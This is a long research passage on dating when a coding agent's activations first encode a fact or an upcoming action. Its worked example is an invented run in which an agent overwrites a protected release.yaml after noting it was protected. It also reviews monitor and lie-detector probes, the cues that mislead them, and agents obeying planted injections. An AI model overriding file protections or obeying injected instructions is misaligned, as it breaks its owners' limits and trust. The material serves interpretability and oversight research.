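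Measuring the false-alarm rate on complete runs is safer than calculating it from single steps. The investigator scores many harmless runs, records the highest score in each and sets the threshold from these maxima. Gao works out how many independent runs this takes; forty steps from one run don't count as forty runs. Suppose the threshold is the highest score found in $m$ harmless runs. It will be too low if all $m$ runs happened to stay below the level that 5% of runs exceed, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. This probability first falls below 5% at $m = 59$, so 59 harmless runs are needed for 95% confidence that at most 5% of new runs will raise a false alarm.

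A probe whose threshold is set to limit false alarms may detect very little. In one of Gao's tests, probes predicted whether an agent would obey instructions that attackers had planted in its tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Another probe's threshold was meant to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% on new cases, which Gao attributes to differences between the calibration and test cases. Each case consisted of ten attempts at a task, not ten steps of one run, but false alarms accumulate over attempts as they do over steps.

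Scores may also drift as a run gets longer, even when nothing is wrong. Park and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary over time:

$$c_t = \mu_t + q\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, $\sigma_t$ measures their spread, and $q$ is set so that only a chosen share of successful runs cross the threshold at any time. On tasks the network hadn't seen in training, replacing this threshold with a fixed one of 0.5 lowered its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged) for π0 from 0.89 to 0.71. The permitted false-alarm rates were 15–25%, which would be too high for evidence about a single incident.

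### Why a strict threshold dates late

When scores rise gradually, they cross a higher threshold later. In the table of invented scores, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the first crossing from step 7 to step 11. This removes the doubtful crossing at step 7, but it dates the onset two steps after the lasting rise began.

A theorem that Itkin applies to language models describes this trade-off. If a detector may raise one false alarm per $\gamma$ observations on average, its average delay after a change is at least roughly

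$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average evidence that each observation after the change provides. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.13% per step raises $\gamma$ from 50 to about 780, which increases this minimum delay by about 70%.

Real detectors are slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin measured how quickly detectors flag hallucinations (statements that a source text doesn't support) using features of the text rather than the model's activations. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. A logistic regression with a plain threshold took 30.8 tokens, and CUSUM applied to the scores of a recurrent network took 11.5. Most of this improvement came from better scores, and only about 4.5 tokens came from adding up the evidence. Tightening the limit from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200 raised the CUSUM detector's delay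 from 9.0 to 13.3 tokens.

These delays cover only the onsets that the detectors caught. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the logistic regression caught 31% of onsets and CUSUM caught 24%. If the claim is that the agent had registered the protection before it acted, the late date from a strict probe favours the agent, because it shortens the lead time. But if the claim is that the agent never took in the notice, the lack of an alarm from a strict probe is weak evidence, because the probe would also miss many real onsets.

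An investigator can reduce the delay by using a strict rule to decide whether there was an onset and a separate rule to date it. In the table, raising the CUSUM alarm level from 3 to 6 delays the alarm from step 11 to step 12, but backtracking still gives step 9. However, a small change in one score can move the backtracked date. If step 8 had scored 0.46 instead of 0.40, the sum wouldn't have returned to zero, and the onset would have moved to step 7.

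### The behavioural date needs a definition too

The lead time also depends on what counts as the first visible sign. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to stop agents before they do harm, and labelled three moments in each unsafe run. To apply these labels to the invented run, suppose the agent writes a script to patch `release.yaml` at step 16, runs it at step 18, and at step 25 publishes a release built with the changed file.

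| Time | Definition | Step in the invented run | Steps after the onset at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The first agent action that shows concrete intent or preparation for the later unsafe act | 16 | 7 |
| Boundary | The first agent action that is itself unsafe, including a failed attempt | 18 | 9 |
| Harm | The first agent action that does irreversible damage, and so the last one worth stopping | 25 | 16 |

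The agent's remark at step 14 that the file is protected is a visible sign that it has registered the fact, but it isn't a signal in this sense because it shows no preparation to change the file. Measuring to the remark gives the shortest interval, five steps. The same run could therefore be reported as a probe that "fired 16 steps early" or as a lead time of five steps.

The harm time is especially easy to beat. Gu and colleagues' text-only monitor first intervened before the harm step in about 60% of 1,260 unsafe runs. A probe that fires before the harm may therefore not have detected anything that the text didn't already show.

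Signals are harder to label than harm. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled all three time points after reading the complete run, and knowing the ending could make an innocent earlier action look like preparation. A second model checked the labels. Gu and colleagues also found that ranking 14 monitors using the harm times gave almost the same order as using the benchmarks' own safe-or-unsafe labels, but this doesn't test whether the signal times are correct.

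People don't fully agree on such dates either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently marked the step at which failed runs of multi-agent systems went wrong. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Some disagreement may come from ambiguity in the question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step at which a run went off course from the "decisive" step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. These steps can differ even when both are labelled correctly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, warn against treating every risky-looking step as the start of a problem. They flag candidate steps automatically, and annotators then decide whether each is the true onset, part of a longer problem or harmless. In the invented run, opening `release.yaml`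 only to read it might be flagged and then rejected.

Sometimes the chosen sign never appears. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) counts the steps between an agent's mistake and its first explicit recognition of that mistake, and leaves the value unobserved if the run ends first. The sign used to measure a lead time can also be missing, since an agent may write no reasoning before it acts. If the agent in the invented run had written nothing at step 14, its first visible sign would have come at step 16, and the lead time would have grown from five steps to seven with no change in the probe's scores.

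## What must be ruled out before the date is believed?

Every rule for dating the onset assumes that the probe's scores reflect what the agent knows. In the invented run the scores rise at step 9, but the probe may be responding to something other than the protection of `release.yaml`, such as a file name, the stage of the run or a pattern it memorised in training. The date would then be wrong or meaningless, so an investigator has to test for each of these explanations.

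### A probe that learns the task by itself

A probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise which inputs go with which labels. Its accuracy then reveals little about how the model organises the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising one word at a time. They then computed

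$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

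Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between read points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read in the first layer. A dating study compares steps instead of layers, and a higher score at one step could come from activations that a probe can memorise more easily.

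Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control to written reasoning. They copied the activation of each reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Linear probes predicted this outcome from the activation with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. Activations from early tokens led to correct answers more often, so a probe could have scored well using only token position. The control gave each position a fixed random label. Control probes averaged 0.62, so position was partly readable from the activations, but the real probes scored 0.22 higher.

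Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks give each word one fixed, random tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompting-based probe learned the random tags with 74% accuracy. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that an activation can't already encode a random labelling. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect a probe, but doesn't prove that it memorised its answers.

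Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure instead how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Imagine a sender who knows the activations and labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels in full. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total cost in bits is

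$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{M} \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $M$ is the number of blocks, and $B_b$ is the set of examples in block $b$. The probe trained on all earlier blocks gives probability $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ to example $j$'s true label $y_j$, given its activation $x_j$. If the activations encode a property plainly, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks take few bits to encode. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the codelengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their codelength was still longer (302 kilobits against 173).

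An investigator could compute this measure at every step. If accuracy is already high at step 7 but the measure falls sharply only at step 9, the probe needed much more training data to extract the protection at step 7 than at step 9.

### What shuffled labels leave in place

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among runs and retrain the probe, as Silva and colleagues did. If the retrained probe still beats chance on test runs, the experiment has a flaw, such as steps from one run appearing in both the training and test sets.

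But shuffling the labels also breaks their link to everything correlated with protection. Suppose most of the protected files in the training data are in a folder called `deploy`. A probe that detects only the folder's name will do well with the real labels and fall to chance with shuffled ones, just as a probe that detects protection would.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on coding agents' activations to predict failure. With shuffled labels, the probes stayed near chance. But the same activations also identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and predicted run length almost exactly. A probe could have used the repository or run length to predict failure, and the shuffled-label test wouldn't have detected this.

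A restricted shuffle is more informative. In a second control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels only among tokens at the same position, so each position kept its real success rate. Control probes averaged 0.55, and all 50 real probes beat their controls. For the protected file, an investigator could shuffle labels only among runs with the same file name and step number. If the real probe still beat the control, its advantage would have to come from something other than the file name and step number.

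### Pairs that differ only in the fact

Collecting data in which the cue can't help is even better. In a matched pair, two runs share the same text, except that the notice declares `release.yaml` protected in one and free to edit in the other. Before the notice at step 6, the prefixes are identical, so the activations are too, and any difference in scores points to a mistake in the experiment.

The runs may diverge after the notice. An agent that has read the first notice might ask for approval, and the probe could then detect that request. To prevent this, the investigator can copy the same later steps into both runs and read the activations there. A further version could list `build.yaml` as protected and `release.yaml` as free to edit, which would expose a probe that reacts to the word "protected" wherever it appears. Probes for other targets can have similar flaws. A probe for a coming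 overwrite may detect only the agent's choice of tool, and a probe read just before a word that reveals the answer may only be predicting that word.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, show that matched pairs can still mislead. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word. With sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many separate features, they picked out the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. Then they switched these features off and checked three predictions:

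- ungrammatical sentences become more probable to the model;
- grammatical sentences hardly change;
- the effect on ungrammatical sentences is the larger of the two.

The first prediction held widely, but the other two often failed. All three held with statistical significance for only one of 13 kinds of grammatical violation, in only one of six models. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features often encoded general fluency. Similarly, a feature that separates the two notices might respond to any stern or unusual line in a tool's output, so the test data should also include stern notices about other matters.

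Research on whether models recognise that they are being tested has run into the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may have been responding to the typical layout of benchmark questions. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which training on paired data that separated layout from context recovered a genuine signal.

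### Position, length and difficulty

Agents learn many facts late in a run, so a probe can appear to detect a fact when it is detecting how much text came before. A researcher can check for this by training a classifier on position and length alone. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained theirs on the token's position, the logarithm of that position and the number of agent turns. On runs of the coding model Laguna-XS.2, this baseline predicted failure better than the best probe at each of four read points, by 0.03 to 0.09 AUROC.

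Neither method could tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. The baseline scored 0.50 and the probes averaged 0.51. The overall AUROC hides this because it combines two kinds of comparison:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs that compare two runs of the same task, which was 0.00068 for this model. Raising $A_{\text{within}}$ from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect) would therefore increase the overall AUROC by only 0.0003. A dating study should report the AUROC within tasks, which here means comparing the protected and free versions of the same task.

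Measuring position as a fraction of the finished run creates a different problem, because it reveals the run's length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor, which scored 0.63 when they applied it a quarter of the way through each run. It scored 0.57 at a fixed turn, after a similar amount of text. Final length alone scored 0.61.

The probe's dates also need a baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe to find a target step in failed reasoning and compared it with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the total length. When any date within two steps of the target counted as correct, the probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten trials. For the protected file, if the probe's onset always came three steps after the notice, its dates couldn't be used to tell runs apart.

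### A classifier that reads only the text

If a text classifier does as well as the probe, the activations may not have been necessary. The comparison is fair only if both get the same prefix. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probed for later events in stories, cut the text at the exact character where the activation ended and fed it to a strong embedding model, which turns a passage into 3,072 numbers. It trained the text predictors the same way as the probes, and a probe had to beat two of them by a statistically significant margin. The paper notes that even this doesn't show that the information was missing from the text, since another text predictor might have found it.

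*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene, and compared probes with a simple baseline that counts and weights the words in the prompt. The probes were only modestly better than the baseline before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The paper infers that reasoning adds information about the decision. But the baseline used only the prompt, so this gap doesn't show that the probes found anything the written reasoning didn't already state.

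The model's output probabilities provide another simple baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe for whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe scored 0.76, which was 0.11 above a word-count baseline but only 0.03 above a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty. The 95% interval for that 0.03 difference ran from −0.07 to 0.14. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in most of the models it tested. But the probes had the advantage of working before the model had generated any text, which matters for dating.

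If a probe and a text classifier date a fact to the same step, the interpretation depends on whether the transcript states the fact. The transcript may never state that the code now fails its tests. If a text classifier can still infer this by step 9, a probe that dates it to step 9 adds nothing to a careful reading. But the notice about `release.yaml` is explicit, so a text classifier would pass at step 6 and no probe could improve on that. A more useful baseline here would be a classifier given only the text of step 9. If the agent had just reopened the notice, the probe might be detecting the repeated text rather than something carried forward from step 6.

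### Probes outside their training data

The clearest record of probes failing on new material comes from attempts to detect truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that needs no labels. It answers each question with both "yes" and "no", and trains a probe to give the two answers probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that are consistent and confident, by minimising

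$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 1 to "yes" for every question about configuration files and to "no" for every other question, and its loss would be zero whatever the right answers were. In the paper's experiments, the method found whichever feature was most prominent.

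Training probes on labelled data doesn't solve the problem either. The truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein cite were trained without negated sentences and failed on them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traced this to the choice of layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers handled both. A researcher who picked a layer by its score on data like the training set could easily have chosen one where the probe fails on negation.

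Tests since 2025 have had mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, and that sparse probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the activation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on "expectation-inverted lying" scored about 0.28 on those five types. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together worked on all of them.

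*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cues behind such failures. The researchers had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' answers with the default assistant's truthful ones. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could identify the lies from the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers under the character's prompt. In a separate compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the eight earlier probes and for the researchers' own.

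| Probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's training data included instructions to answer incorrectly, so compliance no longer correlated with truth. But other cues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers shared a prompt. Compliance could also affect a probe for a protected file, whose score might rise when the agent is about to break any instruction, not only one about the file.

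*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. Representations of generic information mostly stayed the same, but those of information relevant to the conversation could change. A probe trained on early steps could therefore produce a false onset late in a long run, or falsely suggest that the agent had forgotten something.

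Current truth probes can work well on the kinds of data their developers included, but no test has shown one to be reliable everywhere. Before dating an incident, an investigator should check the probe on runs of the same model with the same harness and similar lengths, using tasks the probe wasn't trained on.

### Whose activations does the probe read?

Many agents run on models whose developers keep the weights private. An outside investigator can't read these models' activations, but can give an agent's transcript to an open model and probe the open model instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) calls such a model an observer, meaning that it reads finished text it didn't write and generates nothing. One probe on an observer can check text from any source for hallucinations.

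The observer is a poor substitute for dating the agent's knowledge, because its onset shows only when another model could infer the protection from the transcript. An observer that reads more carefully than the agent might register the notice at step 6 even if the agent never did.

High accuracy doesn't show that an observer is good enough. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer questions correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. An incident may well be a case where another model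 would have behaved differently, and the observer is least trustworthy in those cases.

A monitor that reads the right model on altered text has no access to the computation that produced the behaviour, but it can still score well. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint had changed a model's answer. The monitors were small trainable additions to the model, not linear probes, and they read the whole exchange. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 on the original exchange, 0.95 when the researchers added a system prompt and 0.88 when they paraphrased the input. Across all the models and tasks, the AUROC on the original exchange was at most 0.014 higher than on the best altered version.

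The original wording mattered more in cases where paraphrasing would have changed the model's behaviour, so an investigator should replay the exact tokens, including the system prompt. In these experiments, replaying them worked almost as well as using the activations saved during the original exchange.

### Why a date is one-sided

If the probe passes all these tests and still gives step 9, the information was decodable no later than step 9. It may have been present earlier at another token or layer, or in a form this probe couldn't read. But the onset can be no earlier than step 6, when the notice arrives, because nothing distinguishes the two runs in a matched pair before then. The onset therefore falls between steps 6 and 9, and the lead time to the agent's first mention at step 14 is at least five steps.

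A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites evidence that a change of context rotates and rescales the direction that encodes truth without destroying it, so an old probe can fail where one trained in the new context would succeed. Methods that turn activations into text can also fail to reveal information that is present. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three such methods, and none conveyed information about a hint in a form that a monitor could use, although a linear probe could find it.

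Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B that did barely better than chance on questions about causes, with an AUROC of 0.52. When they used the same activations to build a direction for each question and turned the model's state towards it, accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. The activations therefore differed in a way that affected accuracy and that the probe did not detect. This doesn't show that the model could have found the answers unaided, because they had chosen the activations by checking which ones led to correct answers.

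Researchers can at least state how weak a signal their test could have missed. For Laguna-XS.2, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that they would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. They describe the early signal as weak rather than absent. To argue that the agent registered the protection only at step 9, an investigator would need a similar calculation for the earlier steps, covering several tokens and layers. The probes would also have to succeed on comparable runs in which the agent could say, when asked, that the file was protected.

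## Can an action be read from the activations before it is written?

The probe described so far looks for a fact, that `release.yaml` is protected. The file's owner may also want to know when the overwrite at step 18 first became readable in the agent's activations. That requires a probe trained on the upcoming action. Sarfati built one in 2026 using the coding model GLM-5.3-Flash at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

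### An experiment on shell commands

Each run gave the model a task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, each tied to a fixed version of a code repository. Depending on the prompt, the model had to either fix the issue or write only a diagnosis, in a new file, without changing any existing files. After every tool call, the harness compared the repository with a snapshot from the start of the run, using hashes (short codes computed from each file's contents). A call counted as an overwrite if it altered or deleted at least one file that existed at the start. Creating a file or editing one the agent had made didn't count.

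In the first set of runs, the model had both a shell and a separate editing tool. A probe trained on these calls reached an AUROC of 0.981 on 273 held-out calls, but this mostly reflected a confound. The model used the editing tool for 561 of its 579 overwrites and the shell for almost all of its harmless calls. A scorer given only the choice of tool reached 0.959. The probe could therefore have scored well by detecting that the model was about to use the editing tool. Only 18 shell commands overwrote anything, too few to study separately.

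Sarfati then removed the editing tool and collected 300 new runs, 200 with the prompt to fix the issue and 100 with the prompt to diagnose it. Of the 7,914 shell calls in these runs, 546 were overwrites. Overwrites could no longer be identified by the choice of tool, but they might still be identified by the kind of command, since 91% were Python scripts or one-liners. Sarfati therefore paired 544 overwrites with harmless commands of the same kind. Each pair came from two different runs, at similar steps and with similar prompt lengths. For example, a Python script that overwrote a file was paired with one that changed no existing file.

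The new probe read layer 35 at the token that opens the tool call, before the command exists. On 350 held-out calls the probe's AUROC was 0.986, and in 97.7% of the 175 pairs it gave the overwrite the higher score. Two weaker scorers show how little the obvious cues contributed:

- A probe trained only to tell Python commands from other commands reached 0.655.
- A scorer given only the step number, the prompt length and whether the model had written any reasoning reached 0.576.

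The first probe hadn't learned only about tools. Applied unchanged to the new test calls, it scored 0.940.

### Comparison with the written reasoning

Sarfati also tested whether the model's written reasoning revealed the overwrite. Of the 350 test calls, 156 came after some reasoning, and the table shows how well each method ranked them.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | activation at layer 35 | 0.994 |
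| Language-model judge (Claude Sonnet 5) | reasoning | 0.893 |
| Word-count classifier | reasoning | 0.893 |
| Keyword list with fitted weights | reasoning | 0.786 |
| Fixed keyword list | reasoning | 0.635 |

The probe's lead is wider at a practical threshold. It caught 96.9% of these overwrites while flagging 1.1% of the harmless calls. At the same false-alarm rate, the word-count classifier caught 14.1% and the judge 9.4%. On the other 194 calls, where the model had written no reasoning, the probe still scored 0.978.

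This comparison favours the probe, because the judge saw only the reasoning for the current call and a short description of the setting, while the activation the probe reads can draw on the whole run through attention. In one run, a patching script failed because of a stray change of directory. Before the second attempt, the model discussed the directory mistake in its reasoning and planned to rerun without it, and the judge put the chance of an overwrite at 20%. But the transcript already contained the full script from the failed attempt, and one step before that attempt the model had announced that it would apply the changes. A judge with the full transcript would probably have predicted the overwrite. The study therefore shows that the probe outperforms a judge who reads only the latest reasoning, but not that it outperforms a careful reader of everything the agent had seen and written.

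### A lead of a few tokens

To find out how early the signal appears, Sarfati trained a separate probe on the token just before the tool call opens and applied it to earlier tokens. Its AUROC was 0.962 one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier. These figures come from at most 40 calls, because 60 of the 100 calls Sarfati traced had no reasoning to examine. Each figure includes only the calls whose reasoning went back that far.

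Sixteen tokens are roughly a dozen words, while the coding agents that Silva and colleagues studied used about 700 tokens per step. If the invented run followed the same pattern, this probe would date the overwrite to the last words before the command at step 18, so the lead time would be zero steps.

The decline may occur because the model decides only in its last few words. The scores usually rose near the end of the reasoning, once the model had settled on what to do, as in "I'll just edit the files manually with sed" (`sed` is a command for editing text). Alternatively, earlier activations may contain the decision in a form that this probe can't read, since it was fitted to a single token position. Training a new probe at each earlier position would help separate these explanations. For now, 0.771 is a lower limit on how well a linear probe could predict the overwrite from sixteen tokens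 back.

The experiment also wasn't designed to find a long-held plan. The model overwrote something in 192 of the 200 runs with the prompt to fix the issue, so it edited code in nearly every run. A general plan to edit would be present before the harmless commands as well as before the overwrites, and so couldn't help the probe tell the two commands in a pair apart. Forecasting an outcome many steps ahead would need different labels.

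Even the short lead may not reflect a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before a model mentions a candidate answer may be detecting the coming words. It recommends training a second probe to predict the next mention and checking that the first still works after controlling for that prediction. Sarfati's pairs rule out a probe that detects only that a Python script is coming, but not one that detects a coming line of code that writes to a file. When the action is writing a command, the decision may be hard to separate from preparation to write those words.

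Detecting a command a few tokens early gives a live monitor little extra time, because the harness can inspect the finished command before running it. A classifier that read the finished commands scored 0.966 on the 350 test calls after training on only 738 examples. Sarfati recommends using the probe as a first screen, together with an exact safeguard such as a write-protected copy of the repository.

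### Intended edits and changed files

Sarfati set a threshold that flagged 90% of the overwrites in the training repositories. At that threshold, the probe flagged 166 of 177 overwrites in the test repositories and 5 of the 175 matched harmless calls. Most of these five were failed edits, as one would expect if the probe detects the model's intent to overwrite rather than changes in the file hashes.

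The 11 missed overwrites were mostly indirect. In one, the model ran a code generator that rewrote files, and in another it ran a script it had saved several steps earlier. An agent that wrote a patching script at step 16 and ran it at step 18 would fit the second pattern. The probe might give no warning before the command that changed `release.yaml`, because that command would contain only the script's name.

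The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent had created during the same run. These edits were labelled harmless because the files hadn't existed at the start. The probe seems to have learned to recognise an edit to any file that already exists, including the agent's own scratch files. Someone using it to date an overwrite would first have to decide whether such edits count as overwrites.

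Harmless calls are also far more common in a real run than in the matched test. If the probe flagged harmless shell calls at the same rate as in that test, it would raise about 210 false alarms over the 7,914 calls, along with about 510 correct ones. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, since Sarfati chose the matched calls to resemble overwrites. The probe flagged 10 of 600 read-only calls from the diagnosis runs.

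### Permitted edits, not violations

Because GLM-5.3-Flash never broke the instruction to leave existing files alone, the study can't show how the probe would perform before a violation. A model about to break a rule might choose a less direct method, the kind the probe tends to miss. Its activations might also differ because it represents the rule.

The probe also detects an intention, not whether the agent knew that editing was forbidden. A high score just before the command at step 18 would be consistent with the agent having either noticed the protection or missed it.

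Detecting a fact and detecting an intention can require separate probes, even when both concern the same choice. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool to answer a question reliably, and another to predict whether it would call one. In the late layers, at the last token before the model responds, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. The owner of `release.yaml` would likewise need one probe for whether the file is protected and another for whether the agent will edit it.

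Some experiments include actions the user never wanted. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied a model that obeyed attackers' planted instructions in 141 of 240 cases. Before the tool call, a probe predicted whether the model would obey, with an AUROC of 0.853, but a classifier that read the visible text reached 0.855.

### Tool choices before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) dates an action much earlier. The researchers tested whether reasoning models choose an action before they begin to reason. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), usually with a list of tools. The models either called a tool or replied without one. The researchers trained logistic regression probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the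 first token after the reasoning.

Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Performance dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The probes from before and after the reasoning made the same prediction in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have been wrong.

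This looks like a lead of hundreds of tokens, compared with Sarfati's handful. But whether a model will call a tool may be predictable from the prompt alone. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports that 258 of its 3,652 test questions come with no tools. Many of the others were written so that the tools look relevant but can't answer the question, which makes the right choice less obvious. In BFCL's Irrelevance category, by contrast, the tools are often largely unrelated to the request, so a probe could predict "no tool" by detecting the mismatch, before the model had made any choice. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues include no classifier that reads only the prompt, so they don't show how much of the early signal goes beyond what the prompt alone would predict.

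Other studies suggest that the prompt could explain much of what probes detect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that probes at the last prompt token predicted whether a model would fail a task without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89–0.96. Whether a model needs a tool depends on the task and the model's ability, and differs from whether it will call one, since models often called tools on tasks they could do without them. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, report that the first reasoning token already strongly encodes whether a model will refuse a request. The wording of the request may largely determine that outcome too.

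Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, devised a test that separates the model's choice from the content of the request. They first found that they could identify the required tool about as well with a text encoder that saw only the request as they could from the model's activations. They then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer. The request and the set of tools stayed the same, so those alone couldn't show which answer went with which order.

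In Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer activations pointed to the answer the model gave under the current order 172 times, and to its answer under the other order 75 times. The corresponding counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the result didn't pass the test the researchers had fixed in advance. Only Gemma therefore gave clear evidence that the model's choice could be read from its activations before the call.

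### Pushing the choice one way or the other

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the early signal affects what the model does. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning, separately for cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't, and took the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding $v$ to an activation $h$ should push the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it should push the model away from calling one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The table shows how often the strongest push changed the decision, out of 100 cases in each direction.

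| Model and benchmark | Strength | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |
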